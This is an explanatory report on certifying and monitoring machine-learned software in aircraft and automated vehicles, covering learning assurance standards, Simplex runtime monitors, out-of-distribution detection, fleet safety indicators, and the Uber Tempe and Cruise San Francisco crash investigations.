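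Collins Aerospace took this route with Recommended Cruise Level, a function that suggests the best altitude to a pilot. A compact neural network replaced a conventional algorithm that needed much more computing. Since the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, the function needed only level D. Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its training process. They then agreed on what would show compliance, and the FAA approved the issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that being only part of a larger system did not reduce the usual assurance requirements for the network.

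Ford told the panel Evans covered that the work with the FAA took more than a year and was meant to test the certification path, since the function itself offered nothing new. Recommended Cruise Level was a sensible first case, but an unusually easy one. A conventional algorithm already existed, so engineers could in principle use it to calculate the right answer for any flight condition, including ones no aircraft had yet met, and create as many training and test examples as they wanted. Nobody has such an algorithm for spotting an obstacle on a runway, so the approval is weak evidence that the same approach will work for perception.

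### Learned and learning systems

The FAA's roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. A learning system adjusts its weights during flight (*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, 2022). The FAA will begin with learned systems, as EASA has.

If a system's weights are fixed before approval, its test results continue to apply as long as it runs in the conditions the tests represented. If the system keeps learning in service, its weights could change within days of passing every test, and the results may no longer apply. Two aircraft that left the factory with identical software could also come to behave differently, so a safe record on one would be poor evidence about the other.

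Engineers can still improve a model with frozen weights by collecting data from flights, retraining the model on the ground and releasing a new version after checking it. Valot and colleagues store the weight estimator's learned weights in a separate file, so retraining leaves the program code unchanged. This avoids repeating some software checks, but engineers still have to test the new weights. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation told the same panel that regulators and industry have yet to define how to update models safely without full recertification.

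### A common standard

EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, have had a joint committee on AI in aviation since 2019. Its planned standard (ED-324 to EUROCAE, ARP6983 to SAE) would give manufacturers one process to follow on both sides of the Atlantic, as DO-178C does for conventional software. The standard is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation from August, gave a publication target of June 2026, with about 1,800 comments from an earlier ballot still to address. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE lists a target of 31 December, with supporting information and worked examples due by the end of June 2027.

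The standard's first edition will cover only supervised learning that finishes before deployment, up to level C. EASA and the FAA took part in the drafting, but both have reservations, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for its rulemaking. The FAA objects to the emphasis on how engineers develop a model and wants more attention to the deployed model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to input changes and how completely the data cover the domain.

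The FAA's objection has some merit, and Littlewood and Strigini made a similar one about conventional software. A network's error is at least easy to measure, but the measurement is only as good as the test data. To judge those data, regulators need to know how engineers collected, selected and labelled them, so they need evidence about the development process even if they care only about the result.

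### Conditions missing from the data

Learning assurance works well for some of the problems that DO-178C cannot handle. Engineers can show that the deployed model matches the trained one, and records of data and training restore part of the lost traceability. Statistical requirements give testers a definite criterion to check when nobody can specify the correct output for every input.

A low average error can still include dangerous errors. The weight estimator's average error of 1.9 per cent could include an error of 10 per cent on one take-off in a hundred, if the other 99 averaged about 1.8 per cent. Engineers could set a limit on large errors as well as on the average. But if none of the 2,110 test samples exceeded that limit, the rule of three would show only that large errors occur on fewer than about one take-off in 700. Aviation's allowance for a major failure, the kind that usually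 calls for level C, is about one in 100,000 flight hours. Other systems on the aircraft would have to reduce the risk to that level, perhaps by checking the estimate against a simpler calculation.

Rare conditions may not appear in the data. A condition that arises on one take-off in 10,000 has an 81 per cent chance of being absent from 2,110 random samples, yet a fleet making 1,000 take-offs a day would meet it about every ten days. Engineers also cannot collect an example of every combination of conditions. If they divided each of the estimator's 14 measurements into low, medium and high, there would be 4.8 million combinations at a single moment. Many of those are physically impossible and many others are harmless, but someone has to work out which ones matter.

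Records of normal flights contain especially few examples of the conditions that lead to accidents, because pilots try to avoid them. The invented wheel warning had this problem because its network learned from pilots who had lowered their wheels but was meant to help those who had forgotten. A good tester would probably think to try it with the flaps set for landing, and engineers could add simulated examples to the training data. Thinking of the right combination of conditions to test is much harder for a network that interprets camera images.

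EASA requires engineers to show that their data are complete and representative, and has sponsored research on how to do so. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives on the operational design domain, the conditions a system is designed to work in. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 3 treats that domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers may not know which requirement led to an answer, but they can establish that the system was working within its domain. This is a weak substitute for traceability when the domain is only a list of ranges. For example, a height of 300 feet, raised wheels and flaps at 45 degrees are each within the normal range, but the combination is dangerous.

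Valot and colleagues restrict the weight estimator's output to between the helicopter's empty weight and its certified maximum, so the estimate for an overloaded helicopter would never exceed that maximum. They plan to add a second model to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it would use unsupervised learning, which the first edition of ED-324 does not cover.

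## What can monitoring during operation catch?

Monitoring works best on hazards that engineers can define in advance and measure directly, such as a robot drifting off its path. It is much worse at catching mistakes by machine-learned software, which often look just like correct answers.

### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, lets a vehicle use control software that nobody can verify. An untrusted controller, often a neural network, normally drives, with a simpler, verified controller as backup. A monitor switches between them according to a rule. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority instead of verifying the controller itself.

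Consider a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of the middle of its path. Before deployment, engineers calculate every combination of position and heading from which the trusted controller can bring the robot back without crossing that limit. While the robot drives, the software repeats these steps, perhaps 20 times a second:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a speed and a turn.
2. The monitor predicts where the robot will be, and which way it will face, if it carries out that command.
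3. If the trusted controller could recover from there, the robot carries out the command.
4. If not, the trusted controller takes over immediately, while it can still recover.
5. The untrusted controller gets control back once the robot is close to its path again.

The monitor allows only commands that leave the robot in a state the trusted controller can recover from, so the robot stays safe whatever the untrusted controller proposes next.

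In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a version with two trusted controllers. One drives slowly and can recover from more positions, while the other returns to the path faster. The monitor allows a command if either trusted controller could recover from the result. They made the untrusted controller steer the wrong way in 4,000 simulated runs, which used the same equations of motion as the proof. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path.

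They then drove a real robot around circular tracks, with one or both trusted controllers, and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted. These are the totals for all the tracks and controllers:

| Prediction | Interventions | Breaches of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
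| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The shortest prediction had been enough in the simulation, but the proof's equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting further ahead made the monitor intervene earlier, which left room for these errors. The team found the right setting by experiment, so the proof does not cover that setting. By the rule of three, observing no breaches in 70 interventions shows only that breaches happen in fewer than about one intervention in 23. All three breaches at half a second happened when both trusted controllers were available, and Jäger and colleagues trace them to the monitor switching straight to the faster one.

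In the last test, a neural network that had learned from a human operator drove the robot around an urban course, with a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds. Over three runs, the trusted controllers took over about once per run, for around a second, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. This test was more realistic than the one with reversed steering, but much easier, because the network rarely made a serious mistake.

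### What the guarantee assumes

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) list what must be true for a Simplex guarantee to hold. Their system stops a car when its learned software misses an obstacle. A separate safety layer applies simple geometry to data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The geometry is certain to reveal any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, which gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. The guarantee then depends on several conditions:

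- Any action that passes the safety check really is safe.
- The car starts in a state where a safe action is available, and each safe action leads to another such state.
- The sensors and brakes work.
- Obstacles stand still or move away from the car.

A child who runs out from behind a van breaks the last condition. The safety layer might still stop the car in time, but nobody has proved that it will.

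The team tested the system in simulation by making the learned software miss an obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without the safety layer and in none with it. With the obstacle in the next lane, the safety layer braked unnecessarily, and the car finished its route in only one run out of ten. The team then let the safety layer use the learned software's estimate of the lane boundaries to respond more gently to obstacles outside the lane. The car finished seven runs out of ten, still without a collision. With this change, however, if the software misses an obstacle and also gets the lane wrong, the safety layer may treat something directly ahead as harmless.

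The monitor also has to keep running if the learned software crashes or an attacker takes control of that software. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a system that separates the monitor from the learned software with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual ones. Running a hypervisor requires specialised skills and leaves less computing capacity for both.

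### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A Simplex monitor relies on information about where the vehicle is and what is around it. If a neural network extracts that information from camera images, something has to check its output. An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an input resembles the network's training data. A simple version turns each image into a list of numbers, measures how far that list is from the nearest training examples, and raises an alarm if the distance is too large.

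*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car developed for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. Familiar objects can also look different, as when a network trained on daytime images has to work at night.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that a network can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. They therefore separate three monitoring tasks, which they apply to software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks that the aircraft is within its operational design domain, a second checks that the image resembles the training data, and a third checks for signs that the network is about to make a mistake. An image of an ordinary runway in good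 weather could pass the first two checks even if the network is about to put the runway in the wrong place.

Researchers often set a detector to catch 95 per cent of the bad inputs and then report what share of the good inputs it flags by mistake. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that an uninformative detector flags about 95 per cent of the good inputs too, so a useful one must flag far fewer.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried to directly predict the mistakes of a network that detects road users from lidar. Their monitor looks for patterns in the network's internal signals over four successive scans, half a second apart. The network missed at least one road user in the area ahead of the car in 918 of the 6,019 test scans, or 15 per cent.

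| Share of faulty scans caught | Share of good scans flagged by mistake |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the strictest of these settings, the monitor raises an alarm on about four scans in five, and only 18 per cent of the alarms are real. Picking scans at random would be right 15 per cent of the time. The network's own confidence was a worse guide than chance, probably because crowded scenes contain both more objects that are easy to detect and more that the network misses. Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as a lightweight supplementary signal, not a standalone safety mechanism. These figures come from one network and one set of recordings, so other monitors may do better, but they would need to do far better to control a car's brakes.

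### Rare hazards and false alarms

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if hazards are rare. Suppose that one moment in 10,000 is hazardous, and that a monitor catches 95 per cent of hazardous moments and raises a false alarm in only 1 per cent of safe ones. In a million moments, it would produce:

| | Moments | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 100 | 95 |
| Safe | 999,900 | 9,999 |

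Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, which is fewer than one in 100. If the monitor checks once a second, it raises a false alarm about every 100 seconds. A car that braked hard at every alarm would be unusable, and other drivers would hit it from behind. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

Engineers could require two monitors to agree before the car brakes. If both are as accurate as the one above and their errors are independent, about 47 per cent of the joint alarms are real, but the pair misses ten of the 100 hazards instead of five. Two monitors that use the same camera are also unlikely to make independent errors.

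Monitors could also wait for more evidence before raising an alarm. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes a monitor that compares other road users' actual paths with those the car's software predicted, and looks for a lasting change in the size of the errors. A stricter limit on false alarms makes such a monitor slower to detect a real change, and the car keeps moving during the delay.

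A better approach is to match the response to the strength of the alarm. The car might slow slightly when one monitor flags an image as unfamiliar, and stop only when a direct measurement shows something in its path. A monitor that is far too unreliable to brake the car can still be very good at choosing which recorded moments a person should review after the drive. An analyst who reviewed only the 10,094 flagged moments would look at 1 per cent of the recording and find 95 per cent of the hazards.

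### Indicators for a whole fleet

The hard part of fleet monitoring is choosing what to measure. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) go through the safety case claim by claim and ask what operational evidence would show that each claim is false. That evidence becomes a safety performance indicator, with a threshold that triggers a response.

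One of their examples concerns a claim that a car's object detection meets its safety requirement. The indicator is the number of pedestrians the fleet fails to detect per 1,000 miles, and the threshold is 10 per cent above the rate in tests before launch. The car did much better in those tests than the requirement demanded, so crossing the threshold gives a warning while the car still meets the requirement.

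A breach triggers an impact assessment. Engineers work out whether the problem affects the whole fleet or one region, and which other claims in the safety case depend on the same evidence. If they conclude that the risk is still acceptable, perhaps because another sensor detects the same pedestrians, they record their reasons. Otherwise they must keep the cars out of certain places, lower their speed or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet. Other triggers in the example include a camera that hasn't been calibrated for six months and a car running an unapproved software version.

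Each check against the threshold must cover enough miles to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose the cars missed one pedestrian per 1,000 miles in testing. If engineers checked each 1,000 miles separately, each check would have a 26 per cent chance of finding two or more misses, and so a breach, even if the miss rate had not changed. To detect a real 10 per cent rise 95 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they need about 1.1 million miles. A fleet of Waymo's size drives that far in about two days, but a trial fleet of 20 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need a year and a half.

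Missed detections are also hard to count, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian does not log a failure. If the car detects her at 12 metres, engineers can check the recording to see whether she was visible at 40 metres. If it never detects her, they will discover the miss only through some other check of the recordings, such as having people label a random sample.

Near misses are easier to count. One common measure is time to collision, the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car approaching a stationary pedestrian at 10 metres per second has 0.8 seconds left when it is 8 metres away. An operator could count how often this figure falls below one second per 100,000 miles. But the count may also fall if the car's detection gets worse, because the software cannot log a near miss with someone it did not detect. A falling count therefore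 indicates safer driving only if the rate of missed detections has not risen.

### Keeping the safety case up to date

An indicator achieves little unless someone uses it to decide whether to keep operating. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that attaches monitors to individual claims in a safety case, and illustrates it with a robot that inspects a nuclear store. If a monitor finds that an assumption about the robot's sensors is false, the software marks the claim that depends on it as reopened. It also reopens a claim if a running estimate of confidence falls below a set level, such as 0.95.

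Engineers then sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and decide which ones need a new proof, simulation or manual review. Each claim includes an estimate of the work needed to replace its evidence, so they can prioritize. This would avoid a full reassessment after every small change and make frequent updates more practical.

So far the team has built only the design-time part, a tool that rewrites the argument when verification results change. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also left evaluating their indicators' effectiveness in operation to later work. Both proposals are sensible, but neither is evidence that continuously updated safety cases prevent accidents. Someone must also have the authority to restrict the fleet when a claim is reopened, or the vehicles will keep operating as before.

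### Blind spots

A monitor can fail together with the system it watches. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, describes an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines while flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks. They compared their condition, and the healthier one took control. Both had known faults, and the one in control could not send commands to the pumps. The backup systems did not take over because they relied on the computers to report that both had failed.

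The usual remedy for shared failures is to make the monitor different from the main system. *GURU* (2026) cites the nuclear industry's experience with digital controls, where the most worrying cause of shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. Bansal and colleagues are stricter and bar their safety layer from using any output that the main obstacle detector depends on, because an error in that output could disable both.

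Programs that use the same sensor share its limits, even if the software differs. Serve said its robot's sensors all missed the glass bus shelter, but an ultrasonic sensor, which detects objects by their echoes, might have detected it. Engineers can find such gaps by checking, for each hazard, whether at least one sensor physically responds to it, but this only covers hazards they have thought of.

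### Systems that cannot simply stop

The wrong response to an alarm can be more dangerous than whatever set it off. A delivery robot on a pavement can usually stop and wait for help, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than before. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were trying to recover from a violent upset when their displays went blank. Rushby explains that the display system had reset itself because it treated a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible, although the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

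Engineers can respond by designing fallbacks that keep the system working, though less well. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann simulated an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to steer along a runway. One of their two networks performed better overall, while the other coped better with dirt on certain parts of the lens. Their monitor switches to the second network if dirt appears on those parts, and to a separately assured fallback component if neither network is good enough.

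The vehicle has to avoid any situation in which no fallback would work. For instance, a car should not enter a railway crossing until there is room for it on the other side. Avoiding such situations puts the second of Bansal and colleagues' conditions into practice, and it may mean giving up some journeys or manoeuvres.

### Hazards that nobody measures

In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, pitched wildly as its autopilot responded to essentially random readings. The unit that measured the aircraft's motion had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but its software assumed that no more than one would ever be faulty. Rushby doubts that a monitor could have checked this assumption directly, because it is not always possible to tell that a component is faulty.

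Rushby suggests recording how a program behaves during testing, such as the order in which it carries out its operations, and then looking for departures from that behavior in service. This can expose a problem that nobody has identified. Many departures will be harmless, caused by situations the tests did not include, so the software might only log them for engineers to examine.

Such a log covers only what happens inside the machine. If the bus in Tallinn had stopped just short of the robot, passengers might still have fallen, but the robot would have recorded no collision. Software that monitors a car's driving can also miss errors by the people who advise the car remotely, and such errors played a part in Waymo's school bus violations. Operators therefore need reports from outsiders such as bus drivers, police and hospitals, and someone to investigate those reports even when the vehicle's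 data seem normal.

### Who holds the data

The operator usually decides what its vehicles record, how to define a near miss and who sees the results, and it may lose money if an indicator crosses its threshold. If it counted a pedestrian as missed only when the car never detected them, for example, the count would leave out pedestrians the car detected too late.

Outsiders can check an indicator only if the operator fixes its definition and threshold before launch and keeps the raw recordings. A tamper-resistant recorder makes the recordings harder to alter, and an auditor could recalculate the indicator from a random sample of them. The reporting duties in the UN rules would give authorities some of this information, but an auditor who saw only the reported events could not tell how many the operator had left out.

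Hawkins and Ryan Conmy note that, for privately owned cars, the necessary information could be spread among manufacturers, fleet owners, garages and individual drivers, and across national borders, leaving nobody with all of it. They want a named organisation to be responsible for bringing it together.

### Certification at run time

Rushby proposed using monitors to do part of the certification during operation. Certifiers traditionally examine a system in its final form, but some systems change their configuration or adapt after they enter service. Engineers would write the safety case as a formal argument that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold, and monitors would check those assumptions while the system runs. Rushby did not want this to replace the work done before deployment.

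Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, applied a similar idea to trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the front truck, and software controls the speed of the one behind. The smallest safe gap between them is:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2c

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front trucks, and ρ is the rear truck's reaction time. During that time, the rear truck might accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front truck brakes at no more than c. If the result is negative, the formula sets no minimum gap.

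As an invented example, suppose both trucks travel at 25 metres per second, a is 1 metre per second squared, b is 5 and c is 6. If a good wireless link lets the rear truck react in 0.1 seconds, the safe gap is about 13 metres. If bad weather weakens the link and the reaction time rises to 0.5 seconds, the safe gap is about 26 metres. Engineers who had to fix the gap in advance would require 26 metres on every trip. With a monitor that measures the link, the trucks can use the 13-metre gap when conditions are good, which saves more fuel.

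The monitor supplies only the current values. Engineers still have to derive the formula, show that the measured link quality gives the right reaction time, and check that the rear truck can drop back quickly enough when the link weakens. Reich and colleagues say their method relies on "solid design-time safety engineering" and moves as little as possible to run time. Similarly, the delivery robot's monitor needs only about 0.03 milliseconds for an average decision because a laptop had already spent more than an hour and a half calculating where each trusted controller could recover.

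Engineers also have to turn each requirement into something that a monitor can check. On the A340, a requirement that "the pumps eventually move the fuel" would not have worked, because however long the pumps had been idle, they might still have started later. Rushby suggests setting a deadline instead, such as requiring the pumps to run at least once an hour. To choose the deadline, engineers have to know how much fuel the feeder tanks hold and how fast the engines burn it.

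A monitor that uses a wrong figure from the design stage can approve a dangerous gap. If the rear truck is overloaded and can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of about 29 metres. A monitor that still uses 5 would calculate 13 metres and raise no alarm at gaps between 13 and 29 metres.

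## What do investigations find that assurance missed, and what do they need?

A monitor cannot correct a false assumption that engineers built into it, so people discover some errors only by investigating an incident. But in two of the best-documented crashes of automated vehicles, the companies could have discovered most of the investigators' findings before anyone was hurt.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

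At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, well away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

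| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Reclassified her as "other", meaning an unknown object, and assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Reclassified her as a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Reclassified her as a bicycle, then predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
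| 1.5 | 44 mph | Reclassified her as "other", partly in the SUV's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Reclassified her as a bicycle in the SUV's path, recognised an emergency and held back from braking |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Gave up control as the operator turned the wheel |

The system detected the woman early enough to stop and tracked her until the impact. But each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. It could predict a crossing outside a crosswalk only for someone it had steadily tracked as a pedestrian, and it never tracked her that way.

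Uber's engineers had also restricted emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up too quickly, the software waited one second. The delay gave the software time to recheck the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the car still could not avoid the collision within those limits, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

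The one-second wait and the limit on how quickly braking could build up both mattered. Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. A rough calculation suggests that braking at once, within that limit, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Under the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, the same calculation gives an impact speed of a little over 20 mph.

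The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She was looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the SUV was moving on public roads, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it cited included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's drug impairment and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

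Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and gave those duties to the head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. The company had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. About five months before the crash, it stopped putting a second person in each car, which let it run more cars.

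### What a design review could have caught

A design review can catch a bad decision in the specifications, but it is less useful for finding errors in learned software or changes in how people do their jobs.

| Finding | Could a design review have caught it? |
|---|---|
| The software did not expect people to cross outside crosswalks | Yes. Uber trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, so it knew about the hazard |
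| Changing a classification erased earlier positions | Probably, if a reviewer had asked what would happen when the classification kept changing |
| The software delayed emergency braking and would not brake hard to soften an impact | Yes. Both were deliberate choices |
| Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking | Yes. This was deliberate too |
| The software mistook this woman for a vehicle | Only as a general possibility. Finding the particular error would have taken tests |
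| The operator was looking at a phone | A reviewer could have predicted inattention, but only supervision could show how common it was |
| Uber rarely checked on its operators | An audit of safety management was more likely to find this |
| Arizona did not review applications for testing | No. This was outside the company's design |

Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The company therefore had ample evidence that the software's assumption about where people cross was wrong.

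The most important finding was how the decisions combined. Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. That left only Uber's system, which limited its own braking in emergencies because the operator was supposed to intervene. But the operator was now alone in the car, and Uber rarely checked whether operators were paying attention. Someone reviewing any one of these decisions might have accepted it because another safeguard seemed to remain. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set braking priorities so that both systems could run together.

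### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

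Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. It submitted both reports to a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two into one timeline.

The robotaxi had been tracking the woman well before the crash. It predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could have led them to collide, but checked only whether either would enter its own path. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi then tracked her only intermittently, and she entered its lane 21.5 feet in front of it. If it had braked at that moment, it would not have hit her, but it sent its braking command about half a second later and struck her at 18.6 mph.

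The Cruise car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began moving again 0.05 seconds later. Its collision software had classified the impact as a side collision, and Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of traffic after some collisions of that kind. Such a manoeuvre aims for a stopped state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that a location error also kept the car from recognising that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

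A side camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them. The car stopped because one of its wheels was slipping against her body, which the software treated as a problem with the car's ability to move. Otherwise, it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so an investigator who looked only for broken parts would have found nothing. The car's design was based on the false assumption that pulling over after a collision reduced the danger, even when the car did not know what it had hit or where that person or object was. The 737 MAX's design similarly depended on a false assumption about how pilots would respond.

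Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to move so readily because people had criticised its robotaxis for stopping and blocking traffic. If so, an attempt to fix a common nuisance created a rarer and much worse hazard. A remote assistance team connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. If the car had waited for a person to approve the movement, the team would have had a chance to prevent the dragging.

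In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for a fairly simple fix, a software update, and told NHTSA that an updated car would have remained stationary after this collision.

### What Cruise told the authorities

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise employee posted a message saying that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before the company began meeting officials later that day. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". They did not mention the dragging in their first meetings with regulators, and poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly.

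Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting, but left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day crash reports. California's motor vehicle department said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

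The inquiry came to focus mainly on what Cruise had disclosed. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but could not establish which video the motor vehicle department had seen or who had opened photographs of the scene. It learned of two important witnesses on the remote assistance team only after Cruise had laid off much of its workforce. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw.

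The authorities investigating Cruise by January 2024 included the Justice Department and the financial markets regulator, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). They had good reason to examine Cruise's disclosures, since regulators cannot oversee a company that withholds important facts. But neither Quinn Emanuel nor Exponent examined the company's safety engineering practices. The two investigations established in detail who knew about the dragging and when, but not why Cruise had approved a design that could cause it.

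### Macrae's case for investigators

In *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (2021), the safety researcher Carl Macrae argues that AI accident investigations should follow aviation's example. He contrasts air crash investigators, nicknamed "tin kickers", with the police in *Blade Runner*, who secretly hunt down and remove individual androids for breaking a rule. Air crash investigators examine everything from the technology to its regulation, and ask why people's actions made sense to them at the time. They involve everyone with a stake in the accident, but keep control of the findings and do not assign blame.

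The Tempe crash supports this argument. Prosecutors charged the operator in 2020, but a conviction could not have changed how the software handled pedestrians or how Uber supervised its other operators. The NTSB examined both and made recommendations to Uber, Arizona and NHTSA. American law also bars NTSB accident reports as evidence in civil lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses and companies less reason to withhold information. However, Macrae relies mainly on aviation's record and does not estimate how many accidents such investigations would prevent elsewhere.

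Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, warns that people who know how an accident happened tend to overestimate what others could have foreseen, and may judge a decision by its outcome instead of by what was known at the time. Hindsight could bias the verdicts in the design review table, since the important hazards are much easier to pick out after the crash.

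Investigators can reduce the bias by asking what people could have known or seen at the time. In Tempe, police drove the SUV in the same lighting towards an officer dressed like the pedestrian, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. The NTSB still did not assume that an attentive operator would have noticed the pedestrian as early as the radar did, because the SUV was coming out of a curve. It calculated that the operator had to brake fully about two seconds before the impact. That was 3.5 seconds after the radar detected the pedestrian, but only 1.9 seconds after the SUV reached the straight part of the road.

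Cruise employees called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an unusual collision. That is a reasonable point about the first impact but a weaker defence of the dragging, because engineers did not need to foresee the Nissan to ask what the car should do after hitting something it could not identify.

Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* says final NTSB reports are likely to take 12 to 24 months. The Tempe report took 20 months, and by then Uber had changed its software and had been testing on public roads again for 11 months. But the NTSB had discussed safety problems with Uber during the investigation, so the company did not have to wait for the report to fix them. Koopman adds that the final report lets other companies learn lessons that one developer might otherwise keep secret.

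**Lack of legal force.** After Tempe, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require developers to submit safety self-assessments and to evaluate the assessments. Only 16 developers had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 had permits to test in California. The NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to respond within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied after 86. The NTSB rated NHTSA's responses to both recommendations unacceptable.

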